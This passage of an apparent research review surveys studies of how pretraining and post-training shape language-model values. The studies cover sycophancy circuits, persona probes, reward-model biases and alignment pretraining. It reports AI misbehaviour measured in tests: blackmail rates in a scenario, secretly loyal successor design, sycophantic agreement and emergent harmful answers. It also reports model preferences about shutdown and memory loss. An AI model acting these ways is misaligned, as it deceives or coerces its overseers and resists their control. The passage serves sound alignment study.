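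The researchers measured each head's effect by recording its output on the question without the user's opinion, then substituting that output for the head's normal output on the question with the opinion. They scored the effect from 0, if the model's answer didn't move back towards the correct one, to 1, if it moved all the way. The heads that mattered fell into two groups, one in the early and middle layers that carried the user's opinion and one in later layers that retrieved the answer. On the questions where the model had switched its answer, replacing the output of four opinion heads cut its rate of agreement with the user from 100% to 13.5%.

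The researchers then repeated the analysis on base Llama 3.1 8B. "I believe" suggests a conversation with a user, which a base model hasn't learned to expect, so they stated the wrong answer as a fact in a plain document. They tested the post-trained model with the same new wording in its chat format. Seven of the ten strongest opinion heads were the same in both models, as were nine of the ten strongest answer-retrieval heads.

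Post-training barely changed the answer-retrieval heads, which had an average effect of 0.117 in the base model and 0.118 in the post-trained one. The ten strongest opinion heads in the post-trained model had an average effect of 0.116, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the base model. Post-training seems to have more than doubled the strength of an opinion mechanism that pretraining had created.

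The base model could have this mechanism without any wish to please. The prompt contained "The answer is (B)" and then "The answer is (", so B is a sensible prediction, since most authors would repeat an answer they had just given. The opinion heads also seem to carry a pointer to the stated answer more than the answer itself. When the researchers moved these heads' output into an unrelated question in the post-trained model, it had only about a fifth of the effect of the answer-retrieval heads' output.

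Still, the result shows how a habit that looks like a personality trait in a chatbot can come from ordinary prediction. It also suggests a way to test whether the base model has a bias of its own. A researcher could collect real documents in which someone states a wrong answer, and compare how often the human writers and the base model repeat it. If the model repeated it more often than the writers did in textbooks, forum threads and exam papers alike, it would have a disposition to agree, though not a preference for any particular opinion.

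### Whose values the activations represent

The network's representation of an author's values should change with the author, whereas a value that the network itself acts on should stay much the same across authors. Removing that value should shift the network's text in the same direction, whichever author it is writing as.

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) ran part of this test on post-trained models. They call a representation evaluative if it tracks how favorable something is to the model in its current context. For example, representing an ice cream as good is evaluative, while representing it as cold is descriptive. They trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B's preferences as the Assistant, then instructed the model to play an evil character.

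Researchers gave the model 500 harmful requests and a harmless version of each, all paired with responses that complied. When the model was the Assistant, the probe scored the harmless versions higher by an average of 4.52. When it was the evil character, the probe scored the harmful ones higher by 1.15. A similar probe on a sentence-embedding model still scored the harmless versions higher, so the reversal probably didn't come from the wording alone.

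Steering gave even clearer evidence that the direction follows the character. When the researchers pushed Gemma's activations towards one task and away from another, the chance of choosing the first task ranged from about 1% to 99%, depending on the strength and sign of the push. In open-ended writing, the same direction made the evil character more evil and a contrarian character more contrarian, but it didn't measurably change how evil the Assistant was. If the direction represented something the network itself wanted, we would expect it to push all the characters towards the same thing.

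Gilg and colleagues also found no clear sign of the pull that the shoggoth view might predict, towards one set of preferences behind all the characters. This is only moderate evidence against it, because they used seven characters and most of their results come from characters created by prompts. Steering didn't have a similar effect on Qwen 3.5 122B, and a probe trained on that model's Assistant predicted almost nothing about the preferences of a version with extra training as a sadist. The characters' preferences may be more separate in this larger model.

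None of the results for base models meets both conditions for a value that the network acts on. The opinion heads come closest, because replacing their output changes the base model's answer, but the information they carry depends on what the text states. Base Gemma's activations contain information about another model's preferences, but there is no evidence that base Gemma acts on it. In the coin-flip experiments, the lean that Nguyen found partway through base OLMo mostly disappeared before the output.

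The Assistant Axis could be a starting point for a proper test. A researcher would record how far a base model's activations lie along the axis while it reads real sentences that begin "My job is to", and again while it writes its own. Open collections of pretraining text, such as Dolma 3, should contain plenty of examples. If the model's own sentences lay further towards the helpful end in sermons, dating profiles and job advertisements alike, and removing the difference brought its text closer to what people write, that would be good evidence that the network itself leans that way and that this affects what it writes.

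## What pretraining passes on to later models

Developers build chatbots on top of base models, and usually also build on them the reward models that score a chatbot's answers during post-training. If a base model leans towards certain values, the models built on it should start with the same lean and may keep some of it. Base models often can't handle the format of questions about their values, so researchers can look for inherited leans in the later models instead. They can also alter the pretraining text and see whether the values of the resulting models change. Both kinds of experiment have found effects, but it is harder to tell whether those effects come from the network, its training text or the characters it writes.

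### The words that reward models prefer

A reward model, like the one OpenAI used in training GPT-3, learns from people's comparisons of responses and gives any response a score. In theory, training a chatbot on these scores multiplies its original probability for each response by e^(β × score) and rescales the results to add up to 100%. β sets how strongly the training follows the scores.

Suppose a chatbot is twice as likely to answer a question with "love" as with "freedom", and the reward model scores "love" 0.5 points higher. With β at 2, the odds of "love" over "freedom" rise from 2:1 to about 5.4:1. A small bias in a reward model can have a large effect on the chatbot's answers.

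Developers intend a reward model's scores to reflect the preferences of the people who compared the responses. Christian, Thompson and colleagues found in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) that the scores also depend on which language model the developers started from. They studied ten leading open reward models, four built on Google's Gemma 2 and six on Meta's Llama 3 series.

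They asked a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had the reward model score many possible one-word answers. In an earlier study, some of the same researchers had scored every token in each model's vocabulary this way. A Gemma-based reward model scored versions of "Love" highest, while a Llama-based one from the same developer, trained on the same comparisons, scored versions of "Freedom" highest.

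The researchers measured the difference with a dictionary in which psychologists had sorted words into two groups. Agency words concern a person's own goals, such as "success" and "skills", and communion words concern relationships, such as "family" and "friends". The researchers had each reward model rank 263 of these words as answers to 54 prompts, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst, then took the median rank of each group.

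When asked for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed when the models were asked for the worst thing. A model that only found words like "freedom" more likely in general would have ranked them higher both times. The differences were medium-sized (Cohen's d between 0.40 and 0.43).

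The Llama-based models still favor communion over agency, but less strongly than the Gemma-based models do. On average, the ten highest-scoring words for the Llama-based models included 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, compared with 5 and 0 for the Gemma-based models.

The researchers repeated the test with a dictionary of moral words. When the prompt asked for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and the Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same models ranked the words higher with both prompts, so the higher rankings are weak evidence of approval.

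### Tracing the difference to the pretrained models

Three of the four Gemma-based reward models had 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama-based ones had more than 8 billion, so size could have explained some of the difference. Reward models also usually start from a language model that already has some post-training, so the difference could have come from Google's and Meta's post-training instead of their pretraining.

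Christian and colleagues checked this by giving the same prompts to two language models of similar size, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. They recorded the log-probability of each of 82 nouns from the agency and communion lists and ranked the nouns as before. Both the post-trained and pretrained versions showed the same pattern as the reward models, including the reversal on prompts about the worst thing. The F statistic for the whole pattern was 58.3 for the post-trained versions and 43.2 for the pretrained ones. A larger F statistic makes chance a less plausible explanation.

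This is good evidence that two base models can differ in a value-related way before anyone trains them as assistants, but the ranks don't show how probable the nouns were. After a question mark, a base model may give most of its probability to a line break or another question, so the test may have ranked 82 continuations that the model would almost never write. The prompts also all varied one question and implied the same kind of author, so the test doesn't show whether the difference would persist in a sermon or a forum thread.

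To compare the models' whole vocabularies, the researchers needed a measure that ignored such unlikely words. The difference between two log-probabilities can be huge for a token that neither model would ever write. They therefore multiplied it by the average of the two probabilities:

score = ½ (p + q) × (log q − log p)

Here p is Gemma's probability for a token and q is Llama's. If Gemma gives "Freedom" a probability of 0.05 and Llama gives it 0.5, the score is 0.275 × 2.30, or 0.63. If a meaningless token has a probability of 0.000001 under Gemma and 0.001 under Llama, its log-probabilities are three times as far apart, but its score is only about 0.003. To test the measure, Christian and colleagues trained Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "duty". The measure picked out those words.

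Between the post-trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, the token that most favored Llama was "Freedom", at 0.50, and the one that most favored Gemma, apart from a formatting mark, was "Love", at −0.39. The researchers also compared every post-trained Gemma 2 model with every post-trained Llama 3 model up to 70 billion parameters. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings, and the gap generally grew with the size of either model. A quirk of one small model couldn't explain this, but the comparison used only post-trained models, so larger base models may not differ as much.

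### How long the lean lasts

Christian and colleagues also trained reward models from the post-trained versions of the same two small models, keeping the settings identical and varying the preference data. With a set of about 77,000 comparisons, the difference between the two reward models was largest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first 4,000 of 9,578 training steps, and then stopped narrowing before the models became the same. Training moved each model toward the other. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for words such as "choice" and lowered them for "neighbors", while the Llama-based model raised its scores for "families" and lowered them for "decision".

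At least for the Llama- and Gemma-based models, changing the source of the comparisons made little difference to the lean, but adding about 100,000 or more comparisons from a second, separate collection removed most of the gap between them.

Differences between other pairs of reward models were more persistent. A reward model built on Qwen 2.5 3B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, favored communion even more than the Gemma-based one, and the gap between it and the other two remained even with the largest set. Another research group's Gemma- and Llama-based reward models still differed after more than 630,000 comparisons. But that group used a training method that preserves the original model's ability to write text, which could also have preserved its lean.

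### Two chatbots built on the same base model

If pretraining strongly determines what a model prefers, two chatbots built on the same base model should have similar preferences. Hung (2026) tested this in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* with Meta's chatbot Llama 3.1-70B and Hermes 3.1, which Nous Research built from the same base weights with different post-training.

Hung asked eight chatbots about 15 outcomes that might matter to an AI system, including being shut down, losing its memory between conversations, and being able to leave a distressing one. He used five question formats. One was an ordinary forced choice, and in another the model predicted its own choice. In two others, he offered points for choosing an option with a stated penalty, then increased the penalty until the model stopped taking the points. In the last, he asked how much of one outcome the model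 would trade for another. He then averaged the results into a profile of 15 numbers for each model.

The profiles of Hermes and Llama correlated at only 0.05. Llama's profile was much closer to those of DeepSeek (0.60), GLM (0.58) and GPT (0.57), which share no weights with it. Taken at face value, this suggests that post-training determines these preferences and the base model contributes almost nothing.

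But Hermes gave a usable answer to only 37.1% of the questions, partly because it often ran into the limit on response length. Its profile had a correlation of at most 0.26 with any other model's. If noise made up four fifths of the variation in Hermes's profile and half of the variation in Llama's, their correlation would be only about 0.32 even if the two models had identical preferences. With only 15 outcomes, the usual 95% interval for a measured correlation of 0.05 also runs from about −0.47 to 0.55. Hung says the result is consistent with his hypothesis that these preferences follow post-training but doesn't establish it.

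The format of the question also had a large effect. Hung left Hermes, Llama and Claude out of his main analysis because too many of their scores were missing. In the five remaining models, 87.6% of the stable variation that distinguished one model's preferences from another's depended on the format. Forced choices and one of the two points formats gave negatively correlated orderings (−0.29). An average over formats whose results differ this much is a poor measure of what either chatbot prefers.

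### Whether the two results conflict

Christian and colleagues found a difference between models built on different base models, while Hung found no similarity between models built on the same one. Both could be right, because a chatbot can inherit some preferences from its base model and acquire others later.

Post-training teaches a model what kind of AI system it is supposed to be, and may include examples of how to talk about shutdown or memory. Few developers would train a chatbot on whether love is greater than freedom. We would therefore expect answers about the greatest thing in the world to reflect the base model more than answers about weight deletion do. The high correlations between the five chatbots in Hung's main analysis, from 0.62 to 0.95, are consistent with this. But shared pretraining text could also explain them, as it could explain the similar utilities that Mazeika and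 colleagues found.

The measurements differ too. Christian and colleagues looked for one broad difference across many words and prompts, where averaging can reveal even a weak tendency. Hung needed each model's scores for 15 separate outcomes to be accurate enough to compare.

The results would conflict if Hermes and Llama differed on agency and communion as much as Llama and Gemma do. A researcher could test this by ranking the same words with the pretrained Llama, Meta's chatbot and Hermes. The six Llama-based reward models already offer a partial test, since they came from five different developers and leaned the same way relative to the Gemma-based ones. But if they all started from Meta's post-trained models, they inherited Meta's post-training as well as its pretraining, and Hermes would help to separate the two.

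### Pretraining text about good and bad AI systems

Companies' models differ in too many ways for comparisons between them to show what caused a lean. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) instead trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models with the same architecture and varied what their pretraining text said about AI.

The ordinary version trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of longer and higher-quality text that included multiple-choice questions. In another version, a filter removed documents that discussed AI or portrayed nonhuman intelligence as evil. Two more versions trained on the unfiltered text plus invented documents, such as news articles, lectures and science fiction, which made up about 1% of the total. In one version these documents showed AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations, and in the other they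 showed them behaving well.

The researchers tested the base models on 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to its developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. Each prompt began with a statement that the model was an AI, and the researchers averaged the results over eight versions of the prompt, including both orders of the options. They had written the invented documents around 2,671 of the scenarios, taken from articles and other online sources. They held out the other 1,503, which came from textbooks, to test whether the effect would extend to scenarios the documents didn't cover.

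| Pretraining text | Bad action, article scenarios (base model) | Bad action, textbook scenarios (base model) | Bad action, article scenarios (after post-training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| AI systems behaving badly added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| AI systems behaving well added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The last column gives results for chatbots that had the same post-training and an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

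A model that answers at random between two options picks the bad action 50% of the time, so the ordinary model's 45% doesn't show much of a preference. This model also had the strongest tendency to favor one answer position. The drop to 9% is much better evidence of a preference, since noise would push the result towards 50%. The drop also extended to the textbook scenarios, although the documents and both sets of scenarios came from the same field and probably describe similar dilemmas.

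The documents about bad behavior had little effect when the researchers spread them throughout pretraining, but a much larger effect when they were added only near the end. When these documents made up about 500 million of the final 1 billion tokens, the base model chose the bad action in 74% of the article scenarios and 68% of the textbook ones. With the same amount of text about good behavior instead, it chose the bad action in about 1% of both. These versions started from the same trained network as the ordinary model, so a difference in how pretraining began can't explain the results.

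A lean acquired in pretraining may reverse in later models. After post-training, the model that saw examples of bad behavior throughout pretraining chose the bad action less often than the ordinary model (21% compared with 34%). Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior makes it easier to train away. When they added the examples only near the end of pretraining, the post-trained model chose the bad action 43% of the time, more often than the ordinary one.

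These results concern how the network writes an AI character, because every prompt said that the speaker was an AI system. If the mixture reading is right, text about well-behaved AI systems should improve that character and leave human characters mostly unchanged. If the network instead acquired a general tendency towards loyalty, its human characters should be more loyal too. The researchers could test this by giving the same models a scenario in which a retiring manager can secretly choose a successor who shares her aims.

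They tested one other character, with an invented name. They added 28,872 stories about its good conduct to a model's training text and told the model that it was this character. The model then chose the bad action less often than the ordinary model. This suggests that pretraining can attach values to a character other than an AI assistant. But they also removed discussion of AI from this model's training text, which by itself lowers the rate of bad actions, so the effect of the stories is uncertain.

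### Adding one character to many documents

Minder and colleagues added an invented character to the pretraining text more directly. They had a language model read part of a document and write a first-person comment on it as that character, who follows a written set of principles. The comments averaged 53 tokens and appeared in about a tenth of the documents, adding about 0.55% to the text. A special marker preceded each comment, and the same marker later opened the Assistant's turn in conversations.

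The researchers trained five versions of a 3-billion-parameter model. One was trained on ordinary text, and another on text with harmful documents removed. A third had the comments throughout pretraining, a fourth only in the final stage, and a fifth in both. The third and fourth were trained on the same text and comments at different times, so comparing them isolates the effect of timing. All five then had the same post-training, on 300,000 conversations in which the Assistant answered in the style of the invented character.

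The researchers gave the finished models two-choice moral dilemmas not covered in their training, and used the answers to rank 16 values for each model. The two versions that had the comments from the start ranked truthfulness and justice highest. The other three, including the one that had the comments only at the end, favored learning and creativity. On dilemmas with a risky option, such as hiding fabricated results from a drug trial, the version with comments throughout pretraining chose that option 18 percentage points less often than the ordinary model and 19 points less often than the version with late comments.

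These results contrast with Tice and colleagues' finding that late documents changed a base model more than early ones. The studies added and tested different things, so they don't directly contradict each other. In a smaller version of their experiment, with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, Minder and colleagues found almost no advantage on the risky options, a gain of about 2 points over the ordinary model.

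The advantage depended on the post-training conversations. When Minder and colleagues kept the same questions but used the original answers instead of answers in the character's style, the gain on the risky options mostly disappeared. If the network had a general lean towards truthfulness, it should have shown up with either set of answers, unless the original answers trained it away. It seems more likely that the network had learned the values as part of a character, and that post-training had to match the character closely enough to bring it out. This fits the mixture reading well.

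In further experiments with the smaller model, the researchers replaced the first-person comments with third-person ones or with summaries. The resulting models followed the principles only about as well as the ordinary model. Learning about the principles wasn't enough to produce the gain, which depended on having a speaker who held them.

The character could also influence behavior that post-training hadn't covered. The researchers removed every post-training conversation that cited a particular principle, then asked questions that would normally lead the model to cite it. The model trained with comments throughout pretraining still cited the missing principles about 21% as often as usual, while the ordinary model never did. This shows that the Assistant can use things the network learned about the character only in pretraining, though a model can cite a principle without following it.

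### Adding documents between pretraining and post-training

Pretraining a new model for every experiment is expensive, so some researchers add documents to a finished base model and then post-train it. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, did this with Qwen3-14B-Base, using invented documents about an AI that cares strongly about animals, mixed with ordinary educational web text. For comparison, they trained a second copy with each invented document replaced by ordinary web text of the same length. They then gave both copies the same post-training on 200,000 examples.

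The researchers gave the two chatbots 200 prompts designed to bring out the concern for animals and had another language model judge the answers. The chatbot with the added documents scored an average of 46 out of 100, and the comparison scored 29. The comparison copy was needed as a control because extra training on any text might have changed the answers. The result shows that a value added before post-training can survive it, though a commercial chatbot would have far more post-training.

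In a larger experiment, however, post-training removed much of the benefit of training a model on documents about an AI's principles. Cho and colleagues trained one 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model on such documents and a comparison copy on ordinary text. Before post-training, the first model never resorted to blackmail in a test scenario, while the comparison did 19% of the time. Nutter and colleagues then tested post-trained versions of both, which blackmailed more often. After training on example dialogues, the rates were 31.5% for the first model and 37% for the comparison. After further reinforcement learning, they were 32.5% and 45%. Each rate came from 400 samples, so the 5.5-point gap could be chance, but the 12.5-point gap probably isn't.

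Nutter and colleagues also took the parameter change the documents caused and added it to the post-trained comparison model, which they call grafting. The blackmail rate fell to 1.2% in the version trained on dialogues and 0.2% in the version that also had reinforcement learning. So the change that documents make to a base model can still work in a chatbot when no post-training follows it. How much a chatbot inherits from its base model therefore depends on which post-training it gets.

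Training a chatbot on bad medical advice or insecure code can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects. Using the same grafting method, Nutter and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen3-14B on bad medical advice, in a chat format, and transferred the change to the post-trained version. At normal strength, only 0.13% of its answers to unrelated questions were harmful. At three times that strength, 15.8% were, about the same as when they trained the post-trained version directly (15.0%). They conclude that the base model already has what it needs to generalize from bad advice to bad behavior. This fits the persona selection model's idea that a malicious character exists before post-training, but tripling the strength of a change may push the network into a state that training would never produce.

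### Where an inherited lean comes from

A reward model could inherit the same lean towards freedom whether that lean came from a skew in the training text, a preference for some authors, or a shift in how the network imitates every author.

The experiments differ in how far they can separate these explanations.

| Study | What differed between the models | What it can show about the source |
|---|---|---|
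| Christian and colleagues | Text, architecture, size and random start | Base models differ, for unknown reasons |
| Hung | Post-training only | Little, because Hermes gave too few usable answers |
| Tice and colleagues | Text about AI, with one run for each version | Text can change how a base model writes an AI |
| Minder and colleagues | Comments in the text and their timing, with one run for each version | Text and timing can change a chatbot's values |
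| Nutter and colleagues | Documents added to a finished base model | Added text can change a chatbot, and post-training can undo it |

Before training, developers set a network's parameters to random numbers, called the random start. Training the same architecture on the same text from several random starts would show how much of a lean is due to chance. None of these five studies did this for pretraining. Tice and colleagues said they couldn't afford it and cited other research suggesting that training runs develop in similar ways from different starts. Their error bars show variation between prompts, not between runs. Minder and colleagues warn that their results hold for one configuration and one random start. Nutter and colleagues repeated some of their experiments from different random starts, but only for the training they added to a finished base model.

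There is therefore good evidence that training text can create or change a lean, especially where the models shared a network until the researchers added the new text. This doesn't show that the text explains every lean a base model has. The researchers changed the text on purpose and looked for a matching change in the models. They didn't check whether the ordinary model's leans already differed from what its own text would predict.

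A fuller experiment would train six models, using three random starts for each of two versions of the text. Tice and colleagues estimate about $35,000 for a model of their size, so the six would cost around $210,000. The researchers would measure how far each model's log-odds on a question differ from those of the writers in its training text. If the difference was close to zero in all six, the text would explain the models' views. If it was about 0.4 in all six, it would probably come from the architecture or the training method. If it was 0.4 in one model, −0.3 in another and 0.1 in a third, all trained on the same text, it would be specific to each network, though it might be no more meaningful than random error.

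Such an experiment would still need prompts with different authors. The same steady 0.4 could come from a network that gives too much probability to the author being an American columnist, or from one that predicts praise of freedom from any author. To tell these apart, the question about the greatest thing in the world should follow several pages by a monk, a trade unionist or a mother of six.
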